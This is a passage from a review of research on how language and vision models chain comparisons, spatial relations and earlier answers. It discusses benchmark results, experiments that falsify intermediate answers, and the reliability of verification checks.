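### Varying the order and length of the chain

Researchers need to change one feature of a problem at a time to find out what makes chaining difficult. *ReCogLab* (Liu, Prior and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates problems with a chosen number of items, order of presentation and type of content. The scores are out of date because the models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, were from 2024.

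Nearly all the models did better when the comparisons ran from one end of the order to the other than when they were scrambled. Running them backwards also helped. Each comparison in a sorted list shares an item with the next, so a model can follow the chain as it reads, whereas it has to search a scrambled list for each link. Scrambling may therefore lower accuracy by making the comparisons harder to find, even if the model has no trouble combining them.

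Accuracy also depended on content, and was highest when the comparisons matched the real world and lowest when they contradicted it, with some models falling below chance. Accuracy on items with meaningless names, such as "3x0Bn", was in between. These items are the fairest test of chaining, because a model can't rely on prior information about them.

Longer chains usually mean longer prompts, and either the chain or the prompt length could make a problem harder. ReCogLab separates the two effects with questions about how many friendships connect two people in a social network. Adding people to the network lowered accuracy much more than adding the same amount of irrelevant text. Most models did well in ten-person networks regardless of how many links separated the two people, but in larger networks they were reliable only up to about six links. Friendships don't form a single order, so the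 limit may differ for comparisons of height or size.

The program can also produce comparisons that leave the answer open. If Ben is taller than both Cleo and Dev, we can't tell whether Cleo or Dev is taller. Many of the models answered "yes" too often in such cases, even though the instructions allowed "unknown". Including some open questions is a useful check, since a model that only guesses will otherwise be right about half the time.

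A question about a long order can be easy if one comparison is enough to answer it. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with queues of up to 1,024 people, in which every question is about the two people at the ends. If Amy is at one end and the prompt says that she is in front of Bob, she must be at the front. A model can therefore answer using just one of 1,023 comparisons, and the paper acknowledges that it can succeed without reconstructing the order. Asking about people well inside the queue would remove this shortcut.

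### Given comparisons and the model's own answers

As in the earlier example of Leo and Zoe, the comparisons in the tests of new orders came from the prompt, not from the model's own answers. In the written reasoning for one correct answer, Qwen3-32B combined two comparisons into a chain of three states, then added a fourth state and a fifth, each time starting from the chain it had just written. This is somewhat closer to reuse, because the model seems to have built on its own intermediate conclusions. But it did so within the answer to a single question, and the next question came in a new prompt, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have used the chain again for another question about the same states in the same conversation.

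Suppose instead that a model looks at a photograph of Ben, Cleo and Dev and answers three questions about their heights. If its answers are consistent, it may have derived the last from the other two, or it may have estimated each person's height once and compared the estimates. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, analyse a simple learning model that works in the second way. For any pair it hasn't trained on, its output is one item's rank minus the other's, so its answers to such pairs always fit a single order.

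This kind of scale can't represent a loop. If the training data also included the statement that Dev was taller than Ben, no three numbers could satisfy all the comparisons, and the model would have to memorise at least some of them separately. Cheng and Lippl trained language models on orders with one such exception. The models still applied the general order to new pairs, but they also made systematic errors that the theory predicts.

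Language models sometimes produce inconsistent comparisons without any such training. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports an experiment in which models judged which of two texts was easier for students to understand. Some of their verdicts on sets of three texts didn't fit any single order, though larger models in a family generally produced fewer of these inconsistencies. Not all of the inconsistencies are mistakes, because a model may find no difference between A and B, or between B and C, and still correctly judge A easier than C. But if a model judges A easier than B, B easier than C, and C easier than A, it can't have derived the third verdict correctly from the other two.

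## Other spatial tests in text and images

Heights order people along one dimension, but positions have at least two, and an answer about them can go wrong in more ways. Suppose a model is given a photograph of the park and asked whether the kiosk is to the left of the oak for someone sitting on a bench. It may get the oak's position wrong, which is misperception, or misreading if the map is in text. It may perceive everything correctly but lack the right rule and answer from the camera's viewpoint instead of the sitter's. Or it may have the facts and the rule but fail to combine them. Only the last is a failure of composition, and the three maze questions couldn't isolate it.

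### Directions on a grid

*DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) tested models on chains of directions in text. A program takes a random walk over a grid without visiting any point twice and writes a sentence for each step. The question asks where one end of the walk is relative to the other. The eight possible answers are above, below, left, right and the four diagonals. The program can separately change the number of steps, the order of the sentences, the wording and the number of irrelevant sentences. Each question went to the model in a new chat, so the model had no earlier answer of its own to reuse.

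In one two-step problem, XIG is at XJE's 6 o'clock, and XEL is above and slightly to the right of XIG. The task is to find where XEL is relative to XJE. If XJE is at (0, 0), XIG is directly below it at (0, −1). XEL is one step up and one step right of XIG, at (1, 0), so the correct answer is "right". DeepSeek-R1 answered "upper-right", which is XEL's direction from XIG.

The model may have made this error because it lacked a rule, rather than because it failed to combine the two sentences. The answer is "right" only if every sentence describes a move of exactly one grid step. If XEL were two steps above XIG, it would be to the upper right of XJE, and both sentences would still be true. The instructions explain clock positions and compass directions but not the length of a step, so a model has to infer it from the solved examples. If all eight directions are equally likely, the answer depends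 on this rule in 24 of the 56 possible two-step walks, or 43%.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five models from 2024 and 2025, with the sentences in shuffled order.

| Steps | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 98 |
| 2 | 83 | 67 | 77 | 60 | 65 |
| 3 | 75 | 67 | 53 | 35 | 58 |
| 5 | 65 | 62 | 37 | 29 | 21 |
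| 10 | 52 | 34 | 20 | 21 | 4 |
| 20 | 36 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| 50 | 17 | 17 | 10 | 18 | 1 |
| 100 | 7 | 14 | 9 | 15 | 1 |

Picking one of the eight directions at random would score 12.5%. OpenAI's o1 scored far lower because it often replied that it didn't have enough information. McPheat and colleagues count this reply as an error, since a logic program can solve every question. But the program contains the one-step rule, which the models' instructions leave out, so o1's reply was arguably correct for many of these questions.

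Misreading explains little of the drop on short chains. When GPT-4o only had to translate the sentences into facts for the logic program, about 90% of the ten-step answers were right, compared with 21% when it answered by itself. The program supplied the missing rule and also combined the facts, so this doesn't show whether GPT-4o lacked the rule or the ability to combine facts. GPT-4o's own answers were only about six tokens long, so it had to add up ten moves without writing down any intermediate steps. With 100 sentences, its translations led to the right answer only about 20% of the time, so misreading does matter in long texts.

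The results for o4-mini are more useful, because it reasons before answering. With the sentences in the order of the walk, it correctly answered 80% of the ten-step questions and 69% of the 50-step ones. It must have picked up the one-step rule from the examples, and it could usually add up 50 moves. Shuffling the sentences lowered those scores to 65% and 16%. As with the scrambled height comparisons, much of the difficulty seems to be finding the next link. Adding irrelevant sentences lowered the 50-step score from 69% to 39%, even when the rest were in order. Changing the names of the objects made little difference.

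Replacing the direction words with invented ones had a much larger effect, lowering GPT-4o's accuracy on one-step questions from 99% to 37%. McPheat and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can't use new words systematically, but their solved examples give the same word different meanings. In one story, "voure" stands for "right" in the second sentence and for "6 o'clock" in the fifth. No model could learn a consistent meaning from that, so the test provides little evidence about composition.

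### From single turns to whole routes

A route through a maze is also a chain, because each move starts where the last one ended. *Lost in Aggregation* compares models' answers to questions about single places in a maze with the whole routes they write out. The questions about single places include which directions are open from a cell, which way to head, and which branch of a junction leads to the goal. Guessing would score 25% on any of them. This table gives the percentage of correct answers on 10×10 mazes.

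| Model | Open directions | Branch at a junction | Heading | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34 | 62 | 76 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36 | 33 | 48 | 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38 | 50 | 34 | 0 |

The paper concludes that the models have the separate skills but can't combine them over a long route. The table only weakly supports the first claim. The most basic skill is seeing which directions are open, and the models were only 9 to 13 points better at it than guessing. They could list the open cells in a row 92–100% of the time, so they could read the text, but they had more trouble using it to work out what surrounded a particular cell.

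Compounding errors also account for most of the failures. On average, the models chose the right branch 48% of the time, and a route through a 10×10 maze has about 5.5 junctions. If the choices are independent, the chance of getting them all right is 0.48<sup>5.5</sup>, or about 2%, which matches the success rate the paper reports for whole routes.

The models' choices at junctions along the way are better evidence of a separate difficulty. They chose the right branch 48% of the time when asked about a junction alone but 30% of the time within a route. In 30×30 mazes, the figures were 40% and 12%. Independent mistakes wouldn't produce this gap, but one mistake that counts several times could, because after a wrong turn the only correct choice at the next junction is to go back, and the models almost never did.

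The models also jumped to cells that weren't next to the previous cell. This happened in 8% of moves in 3×3 mazes and 38% in 20×20 mazes. A model that jumps like this has failed to reuse the position it just wrote down, though this failure is within a single answer and not between questions.

Another version of the test let the models reuse earlier answers. A program moved along the corridors and prompted the model for a choice at junctions, listing the model's previous choices and the dead ends it had found. With this help alone, GPT-4o reached the goal in only 8% of 7×7 mazes, compared with 2% when it wrote the whole route. Its success rate rose to 94% when the prompt also stated that the model was at a junction and the program backed out of dead ends automatically.

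That 94% isn't necessarily a sign of good reasoning. In a maze without loops, even random choices will eventually lead to the goal if a program backs out of every dead end and the model doesn't try the same dead end twice. GPT-4o made about 16 choices per maze, although the direct route has only four or five junctions, so it may have searched until it found the way.

### Harder questions about images

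With images, a model can give the right answer without having found the right object. In *MultihopSpatial*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) checked for this by asking models to choose one of four answers and draw a box around the object. The box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

Their 4,500 questions about photographs have up to three conditions, or hops. A three-hop question might ask which rectangular object in front of a sitting person is farthest away. Half of the questions are posed from a person's point of view and half from outside the scene. No question builds on the answer to an earlier one.

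Averaged over 37 models, 59% of correct answers came with a wrong box. Lee and colleagues treat these answers as shortcuts, but some models, including GPT-5.2 and the Claude models, have little built-in ability to give coordinates and may have found the object but failed to describe its position. Models that draw boxes well provide a fairer test. Qwen3-VL-235B chose the right answer 41.3% of the time, and got both the answer and the box right 34.8% of the time, so about one in six of its correct answers came without a correct box. For Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest overall score, the share was more than one in three.

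Accuracy also fell as questions gained conditions, from 66.2% with one hop to 42.1% with three for questions from outside the scene. Mistakes on individual hops could explain this drop, even if the models had no trouble combining the conditions. If every hop is as hard as a one-hop question and mistakes are independent, a model that guesses whenever it fails would get about 37% of the three-hop questions right, slightly less than the models did.

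Questions from a person's point of view were much harder, even when there was nothing to combine. The models got 31.9% right with one hop and 17.7% with three. The three-hop score is below chance, which suggests that the models often used the wrong rule, perhaps by taking "left" and "right" from the camera's viewpoint.

Some individual mistakes do look like failures to combine conditions. On a question like the one about the sitting person, three models mentioned the "in front of" condition in their reasoning but then chose the farthest rectangular object, whether or not it was in front of the person.

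The one-hop and three-hop questions are different questions, so a model's score on one says little about whether it knew the parts of the other. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, instead asked five questions about each image. For a stack of blocks, they are:

1. How many blocks are there?
2. Is the centre of block C to the left or right of the centre of block B, or directly above it?
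3. Which block is the most off-centre on the block beneath it?
4. Is the stack stable, and if not, where does it first tip?
5. Would it be stable without the top block?

Every question started a new conversation, so the models could not reuse earlier answers. The table gives accuracy by question for four of the 16 models, over 34 kinds of image. GPT-5.6 Sol ran with reasoning off, and the other three with reasoning set to low.

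| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.8 | 76.6 | 65.3 | 52.4 | 67.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.2 | 76.0 | 60.9 | 47.3 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.4 | 65.5 | 50.9 | 35.9 | 48.3 |

Scores appear to recover on the fifth question largely because it is easier to guess. Always giving the most common answer would score 41.4% on it, compared with 27.5% on the fourth. After a correction for this, only Gemini, Claude Opus and Grok did better on the fifth.

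Jawaid and colleagues describe each question as using the result of the one before, and they attribute the decline up to the fourth question to composition. But the answers to the first three questions don't determine the answer to the fourth. Suppose three equal blocks, each 10 cm wide, form a stack with A at the bottom. In one stack, B is 4 cm to the right of A, and C is 3 cm to the right of B. In another, those distances are 3 cm and 2 cm. Both stacks have three blocks, with C to the right of B and B the most off-centre. But in the first stack, the combined centre of B and C is 5.5 cm to the right of A's centre, which is past A's edge, so the stack tips. In the second, it's 4 cm to the right, so the stack is stable.

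A model therefore needs both the actual distances and a rule about balance, and it could fail because it lacks either one. Jawaid and colleagues tested one kind of misperception by adding grain to the images, which lowered accuracy by at most 6.1 points. Poor legibility probably doesn't explain most of the mistakes, then, but a model can still misjudge a 1 cm difference in a clear picture. A better check would be to count how often a model got the fourth question wrong after measuring every distance correctly.

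### Giving a model its own answers back

The answers to some questions about an image follow from each other. In an October 2026 benchmark, models have to count the blocks of each colour in objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks. Those counts determine the answers to other questions, such as which colours are the most common. If a model counts four red blocks and three blue ones and then answers that blue is more common, at least one of its answers is wrong, whatever the object looks like.

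When 12 open models named the most common colours directly from the images, their answers agreed with their own counts for only 21.6% of the objects. Even the best of all the models tested counted every colour correctly only 7.2% of the time, compared with 93.3% for people. The inconsistency could therefore come from misperceiving the object differently each time.

After being trained to count, Qwen3.5-27B counted every colour correctly for 68.6% of the objects, up from 3.0%. It still named the most common colours correctly only 35.0% of the time from the images, compared with 74.2% when given its own counts as text. When those counts were all correct, it scored 99.4%, compared with 40.8% from images of the same objects. The model could therefore count the blocks and find the largest number, but it didn't reliably do both when it had only the image. The figures imply that it was right only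 about 19% of the time when given counts with at least one mistake, as expected if it was reusing those counts.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, looked for the same pattern one question at a time. A typical question asks for the difference between two values in a chart. They tested each model in three ways:

- Extract: given the image and the question, write down the two values.
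- Solve: given the question and the correct values but no image, work out the answer.
- Direct: given the image and the question, answer straight away.

If a model passes the first two tests but fails the third, it can extract the information it needs and can solve the problem when given that information, so it fails at combining the two steps. The last column of the table gives the compositionality gap for these steps.

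| Images | Model | Extract | Solve | Direct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1% | 86.8% | 63.5% | 20.5% |
| Charts | InternVL3.5-8B | 90.3% | 97.6% | 66.6% | 28.7% |
| Scenes | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3% | 94.5% | 37.5% | 54.2% |
| Scenes | Molmo2-O-7B | 20.9% | 99.0% | 32.4% | 57.7% |

The scenes contain simple shapes, and the questions combine two counts. Some counts depend on where objects are, so this is the more spatial half of the study. Molmo2 had a large gap on these scenes, but composition failures made up only 17.7% of its wrong answers because it usually failed to extract the counts. A model can therefore be bad at combining counts and still make most of its mistakes by misperceiving the image. For InternVL on charts, composition failures made up 75.6% of wrong answers.

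Molmo2 also could extract both counts for fewer scene questions than it answered correctly when asked directly. Some of the questions only require comparing the two counts, so a model can answer them correctly from rough estimates or by a lucky guess.

The direct test did not let the models write down the values first, which may be the main reason they failed. To check, Wang and colleagues had each model extract the values from a chart, then gave it that output in a second call without the image. InternVL's accuracy rose from 66.6% to 90.7%, and Qwen's rose from 63.5% to 75.1%. In the second call, the model had only the question and its earlier answer, so it had to reuse that answer. The results show that the models can reuse what they have extracted, but not that they would do so if they still had the image.

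Wang and colleagues then trained models to write the values before the answer in a single reply. On charts, Qwen got 91.7% right, compared with 85.1% after training on answers alone. A version that wrote the same values after the answer also scored 85.1%, so learning to extract the values wasn't enough without writing them first. Another version wrote a meaningless placeholder before the answer and scored 85.8%, so the extra text doesn't explain the improvement. These results are good evidence that the model used the values it had written.

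In those tests, the researchers decided which facts the model should extract. In *EgoP2C*, Li, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide this itself. The model receives a first-person video and a question, such as whether a sofa would fit between two objects. One part of the network, the planner, either has the question answered directly or asks up to six simpler questions, such as how wide the sofa is. Another part answers each of these from the video, without seeing the main question. The planner then reads the answers and either asks more questions or gives its final answer.

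This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy on three sets of spatial questions from 41.4% to 50.6%. SenseNova-SI, which had already had spatial training, improved from 45.4% to 52.9%. Some of the largest gains were on questions that combine several observations. For example, Qwen improved by 12.7 points at adding the distance from the camera wearer to one object and the distance from that object to another, compared with 7.2 points at estimating a single distance between two objects.

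Part of the gain came from more training. A version of SenseNova trained on the same main and simpler questions, but always answering directly, averaged about 49%. That leaves roughly four of the 7.5 points for planning and combining.

The researchers also trained the two abilities separately, which helps distinguish misperception from poor planning. The table shows SenseNova's accuracy after the first stage of training, before the two parts became a single model.

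| Training | VSI-Bench | EgoProx | R3D-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 34.2% | 37.1% |
| Perception only | 65.4% | 39.0% | 39.2% |
| Planning only | 61.8% | 43.9% | 41.0% |
| Both | 65.8% | 46.7% | 43.2% |

On EgoProx, which tests navigation and handling objects, learning to plan helped about twice as much as learning to perceive better. The ratio was nearly as high on R3D-Bench, which involves comparing and adding measurements. On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about rooms, planning without better perception made the results worse, perhaps because good sub-questions help little if the answers are wrong.

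In this design, the planner can reuse the earlier answers, since it has all of them as text when it writes the final one, but it doesn't have to, because it also has access to the video. During training, the researchers rewarded some of the simpler answers according to how much each one raised the planner's preference for the correct option, compared with putting "unknown" in its place. Making the same substitution in the finished model would show how much each final answer depends on the earlier ones.

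## Supplying, removing or falsifying the earlier answer

Experimenters can test whether a model relies on an earlier answer by changing that answer and checking whether the composed answer changes as predicted.

### One edit, one predicted mistake

Suppose a teacher has 6 boxes of 8 pencils and gives 3 pencils to each of 9 pupils. The component questions are how many pencils the teacher had at first (48) and how many the pupils got (27). The composed question is how many are left, and the correct answer is 21.

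An experimenter changes the first answer in the conversation from 48 to 53 and leaves everything else the same. The model's final answer is then a clue to how the model reached it.

| Final answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 26 | The model reused the false answer (53 − 27) |
| 21 | It worked from the boxes, or noticed that 53 was wrong |
| 53 | It copied the edited answer without subtracting |
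| Anything else | It made a new mistake |

Scoring answers only as right or wrong would count 26, 53 and 40 all as wrong, although only 26 is good evidence of answer reuse. Testing several false values makes the evidence stronger. If the false values are 45, 53 and 60, a model that reuses them will answer 18, 26 and 33, while a model that computes the earlier answer afresh will answer 21 every time.

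True-or-false questions are less informative because a guess matches the prediction half the time. The maze questions would be better if they asked for a number, such as how many steps farther M is from A than from D. In Maze II, M is 8 steps from A and 4 from D, so the answer is 4. If the experimenter changes the distance from D to 6 in the model's earlier text, a model that reuses it should answer 2. A similar edit could show whether Claude's matching scores on the repeated maze question came from copying. The experimenter would reverse Claude's first verdict and check whether the fourth changes to match.

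If the earlier text still shows the working, as in "6 × 8 = 53", a model can easily spot the mistake, and if it reuses the 6 and the 8, the edit won't affect its later answer. Leaving only the answer avoids the contradiction within the text, but the original question still describes the boxes, so the model could recompute the correct number.

A correct final answer after such an edit is therefore ambiguous. Jia and Mu distinguish bypass, where the model ignores a false step, from self-correction, where it repairs the step, and they take either as a sign that the written reasoning did not determine the output. This is a reasonable conclusion about the edited text, but a model that corrects a false 53 might have accepted a true 48 without checking, so tests with false answers can underestimate how often a model reuses correct ones.

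### An earlier answer that cannot help

The October 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues shows why a better score after supplying a correct earlier answer proves little about whether the model reuses its own earlier answers. Supplying a correct answer does seem less disruptive than supplying a false one, since the model doesn't have to work from false information.

They used 250 pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. In one pair, the first problem is to find how many digits B make the two-digit number B6 a square. The answer is 2, because 16 and 36 are squares. The second is to find the greatest integer below (√7 + √5)<sup>6</sup>, which is 13,535. Knowing the first answer does not help solve the second problem.

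Even so, the average score on the second problem rose from 36.2% to 57.2% when the first answer was shown, and to 58.3% when its reasoning was shown too. The first answer seemed to raise the score by 21 points, although it was irrelevant to the second problem.

A likely explanation is that the prompts differed in more than the earlier answer. The one without context gave the problem after the word "Question" and ended with "Answer:". The one with the earlier answer also told the model that the second question was a different problem and to think step by step. Liu and colleagues sent both as plain text, without the chat format that normally marks a user's turn. The shorter prompt may have led the models to answer too quickly, and the longer one may have made them reason. Liu and colleagues point out that the scores compare whole prompts, so they can't isolate the effect of the earlier answer.

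The extra 1.1 points from the reasoning don't mean much either, because they amount to about 11 more solved problems out of 1,000, counting each model separately. Also, a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, even if the answer to the first problem was wrong.

Another result fits the view that the content of the earlier answer hardly mattered. One version of the test used an answer key to select correct first answers where there were any. Another used the most common first answer. The four models solved 57.2% of the second problems with the answer key and 57.9% with the most common answer. If the second problem had depended on the first, the answer key should have helped, at least where the most common answer was wrong.

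Extra text can raise a score even if it is only filler, so a fair comparison would keep the instructions and length the same and change only the earlier answer. One group of prompts would contain the correct answer, another the answer to an unrelated problem, and a third a false answer that would lead to a known mistake on the later question. If the model reuses the earlier answer, it should be more accurate on the first group than on the second, and make that mistake on the third.

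### False answers to sub-questions

Tests with false sub-answers go back to *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which adapted an existing test for chains of thought. One of its questions is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. A model can split this into two sub-questions about when each band formed, answer them with 1996 and 2004, and compare the years.

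"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" compared three ways of answering 1,200 multiple-choice questions with a model related to Claude 1.3. The model wrote an ordinary chain of thought, wrote sub-questions and their answers in one go, or answered each sub-question in a separate conversation and then combined the results. To test whether the final answer depended on the written steps, the researchers had the model put a mistake into one step, rewrite the steps after it and answer the original question.

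They also cut the reasoning short at various points. The last column of the table gives their score for this test, and a higher score means the model needed more of its reasoning to reach the same answer.

| Method | Correct answers | Answers changed by a mistake | Sensitivity to cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 10.8 |
| Sub-questions in one conversation | 85.6% | 28.7% | 11.7 |
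| Sub-questions answered separately | 81.8% | 33.6% | 20.5 |

Writing the reasoning as questions and answers seems to have made the model rely on it more. Radhakrishnan and colleagues counted any changed answer, whether or not the change followed from the mistake, so 33.6% isn't the share of questions where the model reused a sub-answer. Many mistakes shouldn't change the result even if the model uses them. If it had dated The Shins to 1998 instead of 1996, they would still have come first, and only a year after 2004 reverses the answer. Some answers may also have changed by chance, because the model rewrote the rest of its reasoning.

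The two tests give different results for the middle row. With sub-questions in one conversation, mistakes changed three times as many answers as they did with a chain of thought, but cutting the reasoning short had almost the same effect in both cases. A model that loses a sub-answer can often get it another way, as when the earlier answers were deleted in the park example, but a model given a false sub-answer has to either use it or overrule it.

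Answering the sub-questions separately also lowered accuracy by about four points, so the method with the strongest signs of reuse was the least accurate of the three.

### Following the last answer written

Models can also pass on a false answer simply by copying it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, May 2026) gave models grade-school word problems with worked solutions that ended in a line such as "The answer is 24". Some solutions had correct reasoning but a wrong last line, and others had wrong reasoning but a correct last line. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, gave the correct answer.

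| | Correct last line | Wrong last line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Garcia's conclusion that the last line matters far more than the reasoning holds only when that line is correct, in which case bad reasoning lowers accuracy by just five points. When the line is wrong, good reasoning raises accuracy from 2% to 40%, so the model does use the reasoning.

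Among other models tested on sets of 100 problems, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line 59% of the time, Microsoft's Phi-4 30% and Qwen 2.5-32B 1%. A second version of the test, with a stronger wrong ending, misled Qwen 2.5-7B every time and Mistral-7B 98% of the time. Larger models seem to be misled less often, but all these models are small by current standards, so the results are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

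In the pencil example, this would be like ending the text with "The answer is 26" and asking how many pencils are left. The model could repeat the number without subtracting anything. A test of composition should therefore replace the answer to a component question with a false number that is not itself a possible answer to the composed question.

The position of the wrong answer also matters. When Garcia moved it to a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 2% of the time instead of 59%. In a conversation with several questions, earlier answers also normally come before the next question, so the high rates in Garcia's main test may not carry over.

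The answer line can also distort tests that damage different parts of a solution. Changing the final third of the solutions lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points when that third included the answer line. After Garcia removed the line, the same kind of damage lowered accuracy by only 4 points. From the first result alone, a researcher might have concluded that the last few calculations mattered most.

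Garcia recommends first asking the question without any solution. If a model does just as well without one, its resistance to false steps is weak evidence of how it uses true ones. On these problems, Qwen 2.5-3B got only 6% right when it had to answer immediately and was given no solution.

Another of Garcia's tests gives better evidence that earlier working can help. Garcia supplied a correct solution one step at a time and asked the model for the final answer after each step. Accuracy rose from 2% with no steps to 27% with two and 77% with four. Each step completed part of the calculation needed for the final answer, unlike the first problem in Liu and colleagues' pairs.

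### Replaying wrong reasoning

False reasoning can mislead a model even on a problem it can solve on its own. Dalton tested this in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026), using 100 addition problems and two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one from early in post-training and one from the end. When answering directly, the early version got 99% right and the final version got 98%.

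Dalton also had both versions write out their reasoning, then gave each version its own or the other's reasoning and let it finish the answer. On ten problems that both versions could solve directly, the early version's reasoning led to a wrong answer. Given that reasoning, the early version repeated the wrong answer on all ten. The final version repeated it on seven and answered the other three correctly.

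The difference between ten and seven is weak evidence that the extra training made the model more sceptical. The two versions differed on only three problems, and all three would favour the same version by chance one time in four. Over all 100 problems, Dalton found no reliable sign that the final version responded differently to the reasoning it received.

Both versions often followed the errors, which is the more striking result. Gemma-2-9B, however, usually still got word problems right after Jia and Mu put a mistake into its solutions. Those problems were also mostly easy for the model, but it could continue from the false step and had room to recover. Dalton supplied all the reasoning before the final answer, so there was almost nothing left to do but state the result. Dalton's ten problems also came from natural failures, so the reasoning probably looked more convincing than a solution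 with one altered step.

Even the full reasoning, most of it correct, made the models slightly less accurate. They got 98–99% right when answering directly, 95–96% after reading the final version's reasoning, and 89–91% after reading the early version's. When Dalton stopped the reasoning two-thirds of the way through and asked for an answer, accuracy was only 17–22%, perhaps because the models mistook a partial result for the final one.

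Dalton also tested what happens when a model loses access to a result it has written, by blocking its attention to selected lines while it continued a solution. In column addition, a carry is the 1 that moves to the next column when the digits add up to 10 or more. Hiding the line that used a carry lowered accuracy little more than hiding a random line. Hiding both that line and the one that produced the carry lowered the final version's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while hiding two random lines lowered it to 78.6%.

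The model could apparently recover the carry as long as one of the two lines remained visible. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 28 problems, and other digits in the answers also changed, so the missing carry may not explain the whole drop. Replacing hidden states can change the carry without removing whole lines.

### Inherited mistakes and new ones

A model that reuses a wrong result carries that error into its later answer, and it may also become more likely to make new errors. The running-total test of Sinha and colleagues separates these two effects.

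The models received a list of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model got one word and had to add its value to the total. Suppose the true total is 30, the conversation shows 40, and the next word is worth 7. A model that answers 47 has carried over the old mistake but added correctly. One that answers 37 has ignored the false total, and one that answers 45 has made a new mistake.

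Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model updates the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong. Because inherited mistakes don't lower the score, the test could show that false totals lead to new mistakes.

Simple bad luck can't explain how quickly the models failed. If every turn succeeds independently with probability p, the number of turns before the chance of a perfect record falls to s is

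H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per turn, half of all runs would still be perfect after about 69 turns. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but more than half of its runs contained a mistake within 15 turns. That implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn or less.

Part of the decline came from the conversation getting longer. When Sinha and colleagues corrected every earlier total, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, but much higher than when the earlier totals contained mistakes. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text learns to continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

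This is a problem for tests of reuse, because a false earlier answer may lower accuracy even when the model doesn't use it. In the pencil example, reuse should make the model answer 26 in particular more often, while an increase in wrong answers of all kinds could be a general effect of seeing a mistake.

### How reliable a stored result must be

One way to limit inherited mistakes is to check each result before keeping it. The guarantee given earlier for Liu and colleagues' retry procedure was (1 − α)<sup>N</sup>, where α is the highest chance that a result is wrong despite passing the check. That version assumes the procedure never runs out of attempts, whereas in the full version it gives up after R failed attempts at a step.

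If ρ is the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt while everything so far is correct, the guarantee becomes

[(1 − ρ<sup>R</sup>)(1 − α)]<sup>N</sup>

The first factor covers running out of attempts, and the second covers accepting a mistake. In one of their examples, there are 100 steps with up to 12 attempts each. The check rejects half of the attempts, and 0.02% of the results that pass are wrong. The formula gives

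[(1 − 0.5<sup>12</sup>)(1 − 0.0002)]<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.956

The procedure would succeed at least 95.6% of the time and use fewer than 200 attempts on average, although the limit allows 1,200.

An error rate of 0.02% is very demanding. For a 95% guarantee over 100 steps, the error rate per step, α, must be below about 0.05%, or one wrong result in 2,000. For the same guarantee over two component answers, 2.5% is enough.

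Several checks can lower α. Suppose a model's results are right 80% of the time, and a check passes 90% of right results and 20% of wrong ones. If a result must pass k independent checks, Liu and colleagues' formula becomes

α = (0.2 × 0.2<sup>k</sup>) / (0.8 × 0.9<sup>k</sup> + 0.2 × 0.2<sup>k</sup>)

The table assumes that the procedure never runs out of attempts.

| Checks | Attempts that pass | Wrong results among them | Guarantee for 2 results | Guarantee for 100 results |
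|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 64% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 76% | 5.3% | 90% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 66% | 1.2% | 98% | 29% |
| 3 | 58% | 0.27% | 99.5% | 76% |
| 5 | 47% | 0.014% | 99.97% | 99% |

Two checks would be plenty for the kiosk and fountain comparisons, but a chain of 100 results needs about five. Each check takes computation, and stricter checking throws away more correct results.

The calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent. A model that misreads a wall in a maze may repeat the misreading every time it checks its route. Liu and colleagues make the same point about checks that miss the same errors. Their experiments didn't test the guarantee, because the paired problems were unrelated and the procedure continued even when no answer met its selection rule.

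### Doing the work once for several questions

The main reason to accept these risks is that reuse can save a lot of work. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models study a text before any question about it arrived. The models wrote down inferences that might be useful later, then answered questions using those notes instead of the original text.

In one of their texts, Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. A model can work out in advance that Bob can force a win whenever the number of tokens leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. It can then quickly answer the actual question of how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let Bob win (809). The same rule would settle whether Bob can win with 37 tokens.

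On school mathematics and competition problems, models with notes prepared in advance reached the same accuracy using about a fifth of the tokens after the question arrived. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the competition problems. The benefit was greatest when the question was easy to predict from the text. When models could use many tokens to answer, they did slightly better on the school problems without the notes, perhaps because the notes contained distracting material.

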